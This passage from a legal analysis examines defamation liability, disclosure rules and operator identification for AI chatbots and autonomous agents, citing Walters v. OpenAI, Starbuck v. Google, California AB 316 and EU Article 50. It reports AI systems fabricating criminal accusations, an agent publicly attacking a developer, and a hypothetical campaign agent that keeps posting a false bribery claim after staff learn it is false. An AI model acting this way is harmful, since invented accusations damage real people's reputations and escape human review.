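On this reasoning, a company could avoid actual malice by never looking at what its chatbot writes. The Supreme Court limited that tactic for human publishers in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), holding that deliberately avoiding the truth can be reckless, although merely failing to investigate is not. But the newspaper there had reasons to doubt its story and chose not to listen to a recording that could have tested it. A company that reads none of its chatbot's answers has no such reason to doubt any particular answer.

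### Why OpenAI won

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason first refused to dismiss the case and gave no reason, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

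Cason held, first, that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had used ChatGPT before and knew it made things up. He had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), it took him about an hour and a half to establish that the summary was false.

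Cason also found no fault under either the negligence or the actual malice standard. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes her reasoning at length in a blog post, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Cason also considered him a public figure, partly because his programme drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment, and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that its efforts to reduce such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters called no expert to dispute this.

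Her last ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no loss. He couldn't get punitive damages, which punish a defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. He couldn't get presumed damages either, which need no proof of loss, because in a case about a matter of public concern they would have required actual malice.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much about other AI libel suits. The ruling that the answer was not defamatory depended heavily on Riehl being an unusually well-informed reader who disbelieved it. Walters's lawyers had objected that OpenAI was "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who spreads a rumour while saying that it may not be true (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)). This is a good objection to relying on warnings alone, because a gossip can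 be liable despite giving one. A warning on a chatbot's screen also does not help people who later read its answer elsewhere, such as on a campaign's blog.

Cason was right that a developer is not negligent just because it knows its chatbot will make mistakes, since by that standard every newspaper would be negligent. But a better-prepared plaintiff could have shown what care was possible, for example by having an expert testify that a reasonable developer would make its chatbot decline to summarise a document it cannot read. Even then, Goldman points out, OpenAI is so large that it would more or less set the standard itself if courts judged it by the practices of its industry.

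The media-law scholar Clay Calvert argued in a piece for the American Enterprise Institute that the outcome encourages AI companies to be open about their products' faults. It may, but it could also encourage them to focus on warnings instead of preventing errors.

### When the chatbot accuses its maker

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, brought a stronger case against Google in Delaware. He listed 22 statements that he said Google's AI had made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of the 22 statements was true. It said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

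On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At that stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Google had accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't decide that question. She also refused to consider Google's warnings to users, because she had no evidence of their wording or of who had seen them.

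Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. When the defendant is an organisation, a plaintiff must show that the individuals responsible for the publication had this state of mind, and it is not enough that various employees each knew some of the facts. Google argued that Starbuck had written to its legal department, not to the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams replied that there was hardly any case law on how the rule applies to an AI system and that running one is a team effort, so she could not yet rule out that the legal department was among those responsible.

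Starbuck's most unusual evidence is the chatbot's output about itself. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whom Google's executives disagree with politically, and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly lied, and suggested that he had manipulated it into the confession. Adams kept both allegations in the case. She thought it possible that the AI could examine its own design and had reported it accurately, "sensational as that theory may be".

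Calvert (2026) singles out this theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, whose subtitle refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". A chatbot's confession is very weak evidence, whatever the rules allow at this early stage. A chatbot can generate a confession as easily as a false claim that someone was convicted, and it can give an exact number of users even if nothing counted them. Grok similarly blamed a "rogue employee" at xAI with no sign that it had access to an investigation. If courts believed such confessions, they would also have to take seriously MJ Rathbun's comment defending its operator. Google's logs, its instructions to the model and its employees' emails would be far better evidence of bias, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

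Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams found the cases too different. Cason had ruled after seeing evidence, which Adams did not yet have. Delaware law doesn't require readers to have believed a defamatory statement, so it wouldn't matter if some of Google's users had disbelieved it, as Riehl had disbelieved ChatGPT. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would be false, whereas Starbuck said he had warned Google repeatedly.

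### How a complaint changes fault

Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, when Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and that she had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in his lawsuit date from after then.

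A complaint matters because it can give a particular person at the company a reason to doubt a particular statement. Once an engineer knows about a false accusation, she can ask the chatbot about the person accused in 100 different ways. If 30 of the answers repeat the accusation, she can no longer treat it as a one-in-1,000 accident. If she then leaves the system as it is, the company's responsible employee will have known before the next repetition that the accusation was false and that the chatbot was likely to repeat it.

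How much a complaint proves depends on what it said. Adams hadn't seen the two letters, so she could only assume they might have identified the statements in the lawsuit. Starbuck's complaint about the white supremacist would have given Google little reason to expect a story about a shooting. But Google would have learned from it that its AI tended to invent things about him. That may not be enough to prove actual malice over the shooting story, but a private person could use it as evidence of negligence.

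A complaint also doesn't prove that a statement is false, since people complain about accurate reports too. The company needs time to check, though checking is sometimes easy. James Keene, a former prisoner whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim, which anyone could have checked by opening it. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene added allegations that Google had kept publishing false statements about him until at least late September, long after he told it they were wrong (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)).

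Google argued in January that its warnings meant ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's' *Google* (2026)). Some customers of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, apparently did believe that they do. In late 2024 the company, which no government had ever sued, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers explained that they had read in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices and that it had settled.

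Wolf River's case could test negligence much better than *Walters* did. Readers acted on the false statement, and the company can point to lost business. As a private company, it also may not have to prove actual malice. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter served with its complaint, and is seeking more than $100 million in all.

But so far the dispute has been about which court should hear the case. Google wanted a federal court, which large companies generally prefer. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that it had asked too late (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)) and sent the case back to a Minnesota state court, as Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* also reports. No court appears to have ruled on Google's fault by early December.

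### Judging care instead of knowledge

A legal standard based on what people knew can reward ignorance. If a company tests its chatbot thoroughly, it creates records that a public figure can use to prove what its employees knew, and it can avoid creating those records by not testing. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that because an AI program has no intentions, courts should avoid this problem by judging the people who design and use it by objective standards, meaning by how they behaved, not what they thought.

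Under their proposal, the law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human speaker's liability depends on knowledge or recklessness, liability for an AI's speech would depend on whether the people behind it took reasonable care. They argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a defectively designed product, not to a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter out harmful answers and keep updating it as problems appear. They would have to warn users too, but a warning would not excuse a bad design. Cason, by contrast, gave OpenAI's warnings a good deal of weight. Walters's claim would still have failed under Ayres and Balkin's approach, because he offered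 no evidence that OpenAI's design fell short of a reasonable one.

Ayres and Balkin would keep the ordinary rules for a person who prompts a model and publishes the result, and add to them. They would treat someone who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, as acting with actual malice. They would also require users to take reasonable care in writing prompts and checking the answers, at least until models rarely invent things.

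Ayres and Balkin's proposal conflicts with the reason American law protects careless critics of public figures. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show a guilty state of mind, because people who fear punishment for a mistake may also stop saying things they are entitled to say. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no political liberty and can't be frightened into silence. They add that an audience's interest in hearing the program doesn't change the standard, since the law already allows damages for malicious lies that some people want to hear.

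This reply is right about the program but doesn't fully account for how liability would affect the people behind it. If politicians could sue a developer for negligence, it might make its chatbot refuse all questions about politicians' criminal records, including questions about real convictions. Voters would then lose true information. The point about malicious lies doesn't resolve this problem, because the actual malice rule exists partly to stop publishers from suppressing true statements out of caution.

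The risk is smaller when a campaign's agent publishes accusations that no one has read, because requiring someone to read the drafts would stop very little honest speech. But courts can't simply adopt the proposal for public figures, because the actual malice rule comes from the Constitution, and both Cason and Adams applied it to AI.

### California bans one excuse

California has taken a more limited step. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. It has three parts:

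- **Subdivision (a)** defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that works out from its input how to produce outputs affecting the physical or virtual world.
- **Subdivision (b)** applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".
- **Subdivision (c)** lets the defendant raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that some other person or entity was at fault.

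Baker Botts, a law firm, explains that subdivision (b) covers everyone from the developer of the underlying model to the business that uses the finished product. In the imaginary mayoral race, neither the campaign, nor the company that rents out the agent, nor the model's developer could blame the machine, though subdivision (c) would still let them blame each other.

Supporters of the bill argued that an injured person can't recover anything from an AI. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, pointed out in its *Request for Signature* (2025) that an AI has no insurance or bank account. It also compared blaming the AI to a negligent dog owner blaming the dog. It argued that banning this excuse in advance would save years of litigation over an obvious point.

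The technology industry group TechNet feared that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Another group, Chamber of Progress, complained that the bill listed what defendants could not argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) replied that the bill would not change the basis for liability. It would only remove a theoretical defence that no one appeared to have used in California and that would probably fail anyway.

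TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but worried that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI had behaved, even when it was relevant to causation or to someone else's fault (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025)). In its analysis for the June 2025 hearing, the committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still present relevant evidence. Legislators added subdivision (c) after that hearing, and the Children's Advocacy Institute says the Senate's amendments ended the opposition.

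The amendment made the law fairer to careful defendants, but it also left room for a similar excuse. An earlier committee analysis had described the bill as barring defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. Under the final text, a campaign can't argue that the AI acted on its own, but it can present evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. This defence is still harder to make, because the campaign has to address what it could have expected rather than the machine's independence. It also can't encourage jurors to assign the AI a share of the blame, as some mock jurors did unprompted.

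The law does even less about actual malice. A campaign that says "we didn't know it was false" is arguing that the plaintiff hasn't proved the required state of mind, not that the AI caused the harm by itself. The Assembly committee noticed the problem and, citing Ayres and Balkin, asked how defamation law should work if an AI made the statement, but the enacted text does not address the question.

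### One false accusation, two targets

The mayoral campaign shows how these rules combine. At two in the morning, the agent, which was told to "get people talking about our rival", posts that the rival took a bribe from a building firm. It adds that the firm's bookkeeper, whom it names, delivered the cash. Both claims are false, and nobody at the campaign has read the post. At nine, the rival and the bookkeeper email the campaign's manager hospital records showing that the bookkeeper was in surgery at the time of the supposed payment. The manager reads the email but leaves the agent running, and at noon it repeats the accusation in a new post.

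Assume that a court treats both posts as the campaign's own and that Section 230 does not protect it. The likely results are:

| | Post at 2 a.m. | Post at noon |
|---|---|---|
| The rival, a public figure | Probably loses, unless someone at the campaign already had serious doubts about what the agent would publish | Has good evidence of actual malice |
| The bookkeeper, a private person | Has a good negligence claim for proven losses | Has a stronger claim, and could seek punitive damages as well |

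The first post is difficult for the rival because everyone at the campaign was asleep. The vague instruction is some evidence of what they wanted, but it isn't evidence that they doubted a bribery story they had never seen. The result could change if the campaign's records showed that the agent had invented crimes the week before and that the staff member had replied "don't show me these". That would look much more like deliberately avoiding the truth. An instruction to find a scandal "true or not" would also help the rival, and Ayres and Balkin would treat it as actual malice in itself.

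The bookkeeper doesn't have to prove what anyone thought. She can argue that a reasonable campaign would have someone read any post that accuses a named person of a crime. After *Walters*, she would be wise to call an expert to explain how other campaigns supervise their agents and how little a review would have cost. If she lost her job because of the post, she also has the kind of loss that Walters lacked.

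By noon the manager had read the records and could have switched the agent off. The campaign can still say that nobody chose the words of the second post, but the manager knew that the agent had made the accusation, that it was false and that the agent was still publishing. The case would be weaker if the email had contained only a denial, because guilty people deny accusations too, or if it had gone to an inbox that nobody read. Google's argument about its legal department is a version of the point about the unread inbox.

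If the agent had not posted again, the rival would have a harder case. Courts generally judge actual malice at the time of publication, and in *Sullivan* the Supreme Court found the newspaper's failure to retract insufficient proof of it. The rival could argue that leaving the first post up after nine was a new publication, as in the tavern wall case, but American courts usually treat a web post as published only once.

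In California, AB 316 would stop the campaign from arguing in its defence against either target that the agent acted on its own. This would make little difference to the rival's claim over the first post, which fails for lack of actual malice. Ayres and Balkin's proposal could reverse that result, because the rival, like the bookkeeper, would then need to prove only that the campaign had been careless.

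Both targets could complain within hours because they knew which campaign to write to. Scott Shambaugh had no address for MJ Rathbun's operator and had to appeal to OpenClaw users in public. An operator who can't be reached is also harder to put on notice, so anonymity can make actual malice harder to prove as well as protect the operator from a lawsuit.

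## Do bot disclosure rules show who is responsible?

Scott Shambaugh knew from the start that MJ Rathbun was a bot, and he closed its request for that reason. He didn't know who ran it, and he couldn't have found out from a label saying "bot".

Lawmakers and platforms mostly require people to disclose that a message comes from a bot, or that a picture, recording or text is synthetic. These disclosures help an audience decide how much to believe. But a person who wants a retraction or damages has to know who runs the bot, and few rules require operators to identify themselves publicly.

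### Revealing that a machine is speaking

California's SB 1001, which took effect in July 2019, was the first US law on bots, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. It covers online accounts whose posts and actions are all, or nearly all, automated. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only by doing all of the following:

- using a bot to communicate with someone in California online;
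- intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- doing so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication;
- aiming to bring about a sale or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly discloses that an account is a bot is not liable under this section, and the disclosure doesn't have to identify who runs the account.

Suppose the imaginary mayoral campaign is in California, and its agent posts the bribery story under the name of an invented local resident. The campaign wants to influence a vote, and the invented name suggests that it meant to pass the agent off as a person. But nobody at the campaign had read the post, so the campaign could argue that nobody knowingly deceived readers about its content. A vague instruction helps the campaign here much as it does against a claim of actual malice. The campaign could also avoid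 the law by writing "automated account" on the agent's profile. SB 1001 would not have covered the attack on Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun's operator wasn't selling anything or trying to sway an election.

SB 1001 has no enforcement clause, so prosecutors would have to use California's general law against unfair business practices, and a campaign could argue that it isn't a business. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to strengthen SB 1001, cites no case brought under the law in its first six years, though prosecutors may have sent warnings or reached settlements that never became public.

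The bill, AB 410, would have removed the intent requirement and the limit to sales and votes. A bot would have had to identify itself in its first message and answer truthfully if asked whether it was human. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 for each violation. The bill would also have repealed a clause stating that SB 1001 imposes no duty on platforms, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explains that this would have affected only bots that platforms run themselves.

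The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and Microsoft supported it. But a Senate committee held it back in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), so SB 1001 remains unchanged. Even AB 410 would not have required a bot to name its operator.

In September 2026 California did pass a narrower law on customer service, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable customer is likely to be misled. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

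The right to reach a person may help customers more than a label identifying the bot. A customer in Jake Moffatt's position doesn't need a label to know which airline to complain to, but an employee could correct the chatbot's mistake before the customer buys a ticket.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required similar disclosure since 2 August 2026. It divides the duties between the "provider", the company that offers an AI system under its own name, and the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses it under their own authority. In the mayoral race, the company renting out the agent would be the provider, and the campaign operating it would be the deployer.

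Under the EU's AI Act, the provider must design the system so that people are told it is an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

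### Revealing that content is synthetic

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the duty had taken effect, so no part of Article 50 still has a grace period.

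These marks are meant to show that an AI made or altered something. Article 50 doesn't require them to identify the user who requested it.

Operators must visibly label a deepfake as artificial, and can't rely on the provider's hidden mark instead. They must still label an evidently satirical or artistic work, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. Under a rule like this, the White House could not have justified leaving its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong unlabelled just by calling it a meme. Viewers would have learned from the label that the tears might not be real.

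AI-generated text needs a visible label if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission includes politics, public health and consumer safety among such matters, so a bribery accusation against a candidate would count. Text that a person has reviewed is exempt, and this exemption matters more for responsibility than the label does.

China also requires labels but gives platforms a larger role. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded identifiers. Sites that distribute content must check files for hidden labels and add visible ones where they identify AI-generated material, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (2025). In the EU, by contrast, a platform that only hosts other people's AI-generated posts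 is not a deployer. The European Commission encourages it to preserve labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it to. Very large platforms do have separate duties to reduce risks under the Digital Services Act.

Chinese regulators stepped up enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September, a national campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. These are the government's own figures, and they cover everything from impersonation to vulgar content, so they don't show how many people follow the labelling rules.

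### Revealing who runs the machine

An older California law on telephone calls is one of the more useful rules for a target, because the person called learns both that a machine will speak and whom to complain to. Before an automatic dialling device plays a recorded message, a live person must give the name, address and telephone number of the organisation behind the call. The caller must also say if the recording uses an artificial voice.

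Political advertising law also tends to focus on names. US federal rules require many paid political ads, including online ones, to state who paid for them. But the sponsor can be a group with an uninformative name, such as Citizens for Sanity. The rules also generally don't cover unpaid posts by an agent.

The European Commission's position on AI agents goes further than the other bot rules discussed so far. The Commission states that providers must design agents to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting", because people need to know who delegated authority to an agent and who is accountable for the consequences. A provider that can't predict whether an agent will interact with people should instruct it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

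The legal basis for the second half of this duty is weak. The law's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could reasonably argue that the Commission has added a requirement that legislators left out. The duty also applies only to direct, two-way interaction. MJ Rathbun's exchanges on GitHub would probably count, because people could reply and the agent could answer, but a post on its blog might not.

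Under Article 50, an operator doesn't have to label AI-generated text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission sets a fairly high standard for both human review and editorial responsibility. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having another AI review the text doesn't count. If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to find their identity and contact details easily.

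Under this provision, a publisher has to check the text, and should say who answers for it, only if the publisher wants to leave off the AI label. The mayoral campaign could therefore let its agent publish unread accusations, label each one "AI-generated", and comply with this part of Article 50 without putting its name on any of them. Other laws may still require the campaign's name or prohibit the accusations.

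Even so, the exception gives honest publishers a good reason to accept responsibility, since many would rather not put an AI label on their work. Legislators could build on this by requiring a named person to take responsibility for every AI-generated accusation, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

Chinese law helps officials trace AI-generated posts to a person, but the public mostly can't do the same. Under Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the hidden label must include the service provider's name or code and a content number. Article 9 lets users request output without a visible label, but the provider must then keep records of who received it for at least six months. China also requires most online services to verify their users' identities. With the provider's help, the authorities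 may therefore be able to identify the person behind a post, while someone accused in the post sees only that an AI made it.

### What platforms require

Platforms' own rules cover many posts that the law doesn't. Twitter, now X, introduced its label for automated accounts in 2022, and Meta and YouTube introduced their current approaches to AI labels in 2024.

| Platform | What it requires | What the public can see |
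|---|---|---|
| X | Developers' bots must indicate that they are bots and who is responsible for them. An operator can link a bot to a managing account | A label reading "Automated by", followed by the managing account's name |
| GitHub | A human must set up a machine account, give a valid email address and accept responsibility for what it does | A username, with no requirement to name the owner |
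| Meta | Users must disclose realistic AI-made video and audio. Political advertisers must also confirm their identity | An "AI info" label and, on political ads, the name of whoever paid |
| YouTube | Creators must disclose realistic material that they made or altered with AI | A note in the description, or on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as elections |

X's label comes closest to showing the public who runs a bot, but the managing account can belong to somebody using a false name. GitHub's terms more clearly make the owner of a machine account ultimately responsible for its actions, even if several people direct it. An operator who says the agent acted on its own has therefore already accepted responsibility for what it did. But the agreement is with GitHub, and a target can't enforce it without knowing who accepted it.

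Evidence on compliance is patchy and mostly unfavourable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2024 study by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues, in which bots built on models like those behind ChatGPT easily created social media accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. Most major platforms had policies against such bots. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see the note. One video can't show how often each platform fails, but this one carried an industry-standard marker that software could have read.

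### Operators who ignore the rules

Disclosure rules work best on people who are not trying to hide. Steve Kramer's robocall in New Hampshire showed someone else's telephone number, and a duty to announce an artificial voice would not have stopped a person willing to do that. Breaching Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but that threat means little to an operator the regulator cannot identify.

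The AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described a private "social experiment", might well have qualified for this exclusion. It spares ordinary people from regulation, but it works badly for harmful speech because a hobbyist's agent can damage a reputation as much as a company's can.

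The provider's duties would still apply, but it isn't always clear who the provider is. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems but not to free components that aren't AI systems themselves. A hobbyist who combines free agent software with a rented model may be the one who built the finished system, and may also be able to delete any instruction telling the agent to identify itself.

A company can also avoid the labelling duty by leaving decisions about AI to an agency. The European Commission explains that a business that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. The agency then has to label any deepfake, and the client can truthfully say that it never decided to use one. This is reasonable for a client that only wants an advertisement, but it also rewards a client that deliberately avoids asking whether the agency will use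 AI.

The Commission says an organisation can be a deployer without technical control over an AI system, as long as it decides what to use the system for and how. So a campaign can't avoid the labelling duty by saying it didn't know how the agent worked. It also can't pass the duty to the staff member who typed the instruction, because the Commission doesn't treat employees acting under an organisation's instructions and control as separate deployers.

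Disclosure rules can still help against dishonest operators. A platform can remove an unlabelled bot without first working out whether the bot's accusation is true. Under the AI Act, anyone who believes someone has broken the rules can complain to a regulator. The regulator may be able to get information from a known provider even when the operator is anonymous. However, if most honest operators label their bots, readers may assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person, which would make unlabelled bots more convincing.

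### When a label helps the operator

Following the rules may benefit an operator. Khadpe and colleagues found no significant benefit from an AI label alone on unkind messages. But an operator can truthfully cite the label to show that an AI was involved, then claim that the AI made the harmful choice, which is what reduced blame in Carro and Lagnado's experiment.

Labels can also help a defendant in court. OpenAI's warnings about false answers helped it defeat Walters's claim, and a campaign could try the same argument by writing "AI-generated and may contain errors" under every accusation. This should be a weaker defence for a campaign than for a general-purpose chatbot, because the campaign publishes the accusation to voters hoping they will believe it. Under the AI Act, labelling something doesn't make it lawful.

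The risk depends partly on the label's wording. If a label says only "This post was written by AI," readers have to guess who wanted it written. They would know how the campaign produced the post and whom to question if the label said "This post was written by an AI agent run by the Smith campaign." That label would be harder to use as an excuse and only slightly longer.

### Anonymous speech

Naming the operator also threatens legitimate speech more than any other kind of disclosure. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court overturned a $100 fine against Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. Anonymity can protect a speaker from retaliation and lets readers consider an argument without being influenced by who made it. A worker who uses an agent to publish evidence of an employer's wrongdoing may have as much reason to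 stay anonymous as McIntyre did.

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue that even a rule that requires only the word "bot" can threaten anonymity once someone tries to enforce it. If officials suspect that an account is an unlabelled bot, its owner may have to prove that a human writes the posts, which could mean revealing who that human is. Lamo and Calo also point out that some bots are works of art or satire whose effect depends on people being unsure what they are. They are more open to narrow rules aimed at particular harms, which is the approach California took in SB 1001.

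The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly objected to AB 410. It argued that requiring all bots, rather than only deceptive ones, to identify themselves served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. It added that people write the code even for sophisticated chatbots.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called both claims debatable. It noted that courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than other limits on speech and routinely uphold them. AB 410 would have let bots discuss anything as long as they disclosed that they were bots. The committee also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that technology may weaken the connection between an AI's expressive choices and a human's right to free speech. The committee's amendments would have exempted bots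 under human oversight, whose words are more likely to be a person's own.

Lawmakers who defend disclosure by stressing a bot's independence should expect operators to cite them when denying responsibility. An operator may say that if a bot's words have too little connection with the operator to count as the operator's protected speech, the connection is also too weak to make the operator responsible for them. That doesn't follow, because a person can be responsible for running a machine without having expressed themselves through it.

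Courts can also strike down laws that require badly designed labels. More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, and many require a label. California's AB 2839 required one even on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, challenged the law, and a federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024. The judge noted that a label of the required size would have filled Kohls's screen. The court struck the law down in 2025. The EU's lighter requirement for satire avoids that problem.

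Courts have been more willing to accept rules that require election ads to name their sponsors. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend freely on such ads but upheld the requirement to say who was behind them. This suggests that lawmakers could require a campaign to put its name on its AI agents' posts, though a law covering every private person who uses an agent would be much harder to defend.

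For those people, existing law on anonymous critics offers a compromise. Under the test in *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), which many American courts have followed or adapted, a plaintiff who wants to unmask an anonymous speaker must try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence that the claim is sound. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's interest in staying anonymous. A similar test could protect a whistleblower who uses an agent while letting someone in Shambaugh's position learn who ran the agent that attacked him, if someone has a reliable record of the operator's name.

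## How can an autonomous agent be tied to someone who must answer for it?

Scott Shambaugh could not have won damages from MJ Rathbun's operator without finding out who the operator was. A court can order a company to name an anonymous operator, but the company can comply only if it knows the name. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed ways to record who runs an agent before it harms anyone. These proposals include digital credentials, activity logs and a new kind of company for AI agents to manage.

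### Unmasking an operator

In the United States, the target of an anonymous statement can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena companies that may know who made it. This often takes at least two subpoenas. In a case like Shambaugh's, the first would go to GitHub, which might have the operator's email address and the internet addresses the account connected from. The second would require an internet provider to identify the customer using one of those addresses at the time. English courts can make similar orders. In *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), the House of Lords held that someone innocently mixed up in another person's wrongdoing may have to identify the wrongdoer.

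The company that supplies the agent's model may know more than the platform does. It often has payment details, and it may have kept the prompts, which could show whether the operator ordered the attack. But the target can't tell from a blog post which model wrote it, and so may not know which company to ask. The US Stored Communications Act also generally stops email and messaging companies from giving private litigants the contents of messages, though it is unsettled how far it protects prompts sent to an AI company.

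An operator who downloads a model and runs it at home leaves none of these records with a model provider. Using several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, makes the evidence harder to collect. An operator can also connect through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Delay helps the operator because many US states allow only a year to sue for defamation, and internet providers may delete their records sooner.

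### Credentials and logs

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and attaching information that other people may need, such as whom to contact if the instance malfunctions. They compare this to identifying aircraft, since investigators need to know which particular Boeing 747 was in an accident as well as what all 747s have in common.

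An identifier can show that two posts came from the same agent without showing who runs it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and another group of colleagues discuss linking agents to the legal identity of a person or company. In the imaginary mayoral race, this could work as follows:

1. The company that rents out the agent checks the campaign's identity, as a bank checks a new customer's, and keeps a record.
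2. It gives the agent a credential, a digital file with an identifier, an expiry date and a list of what the agent may do. The company signs the file with a secret key.
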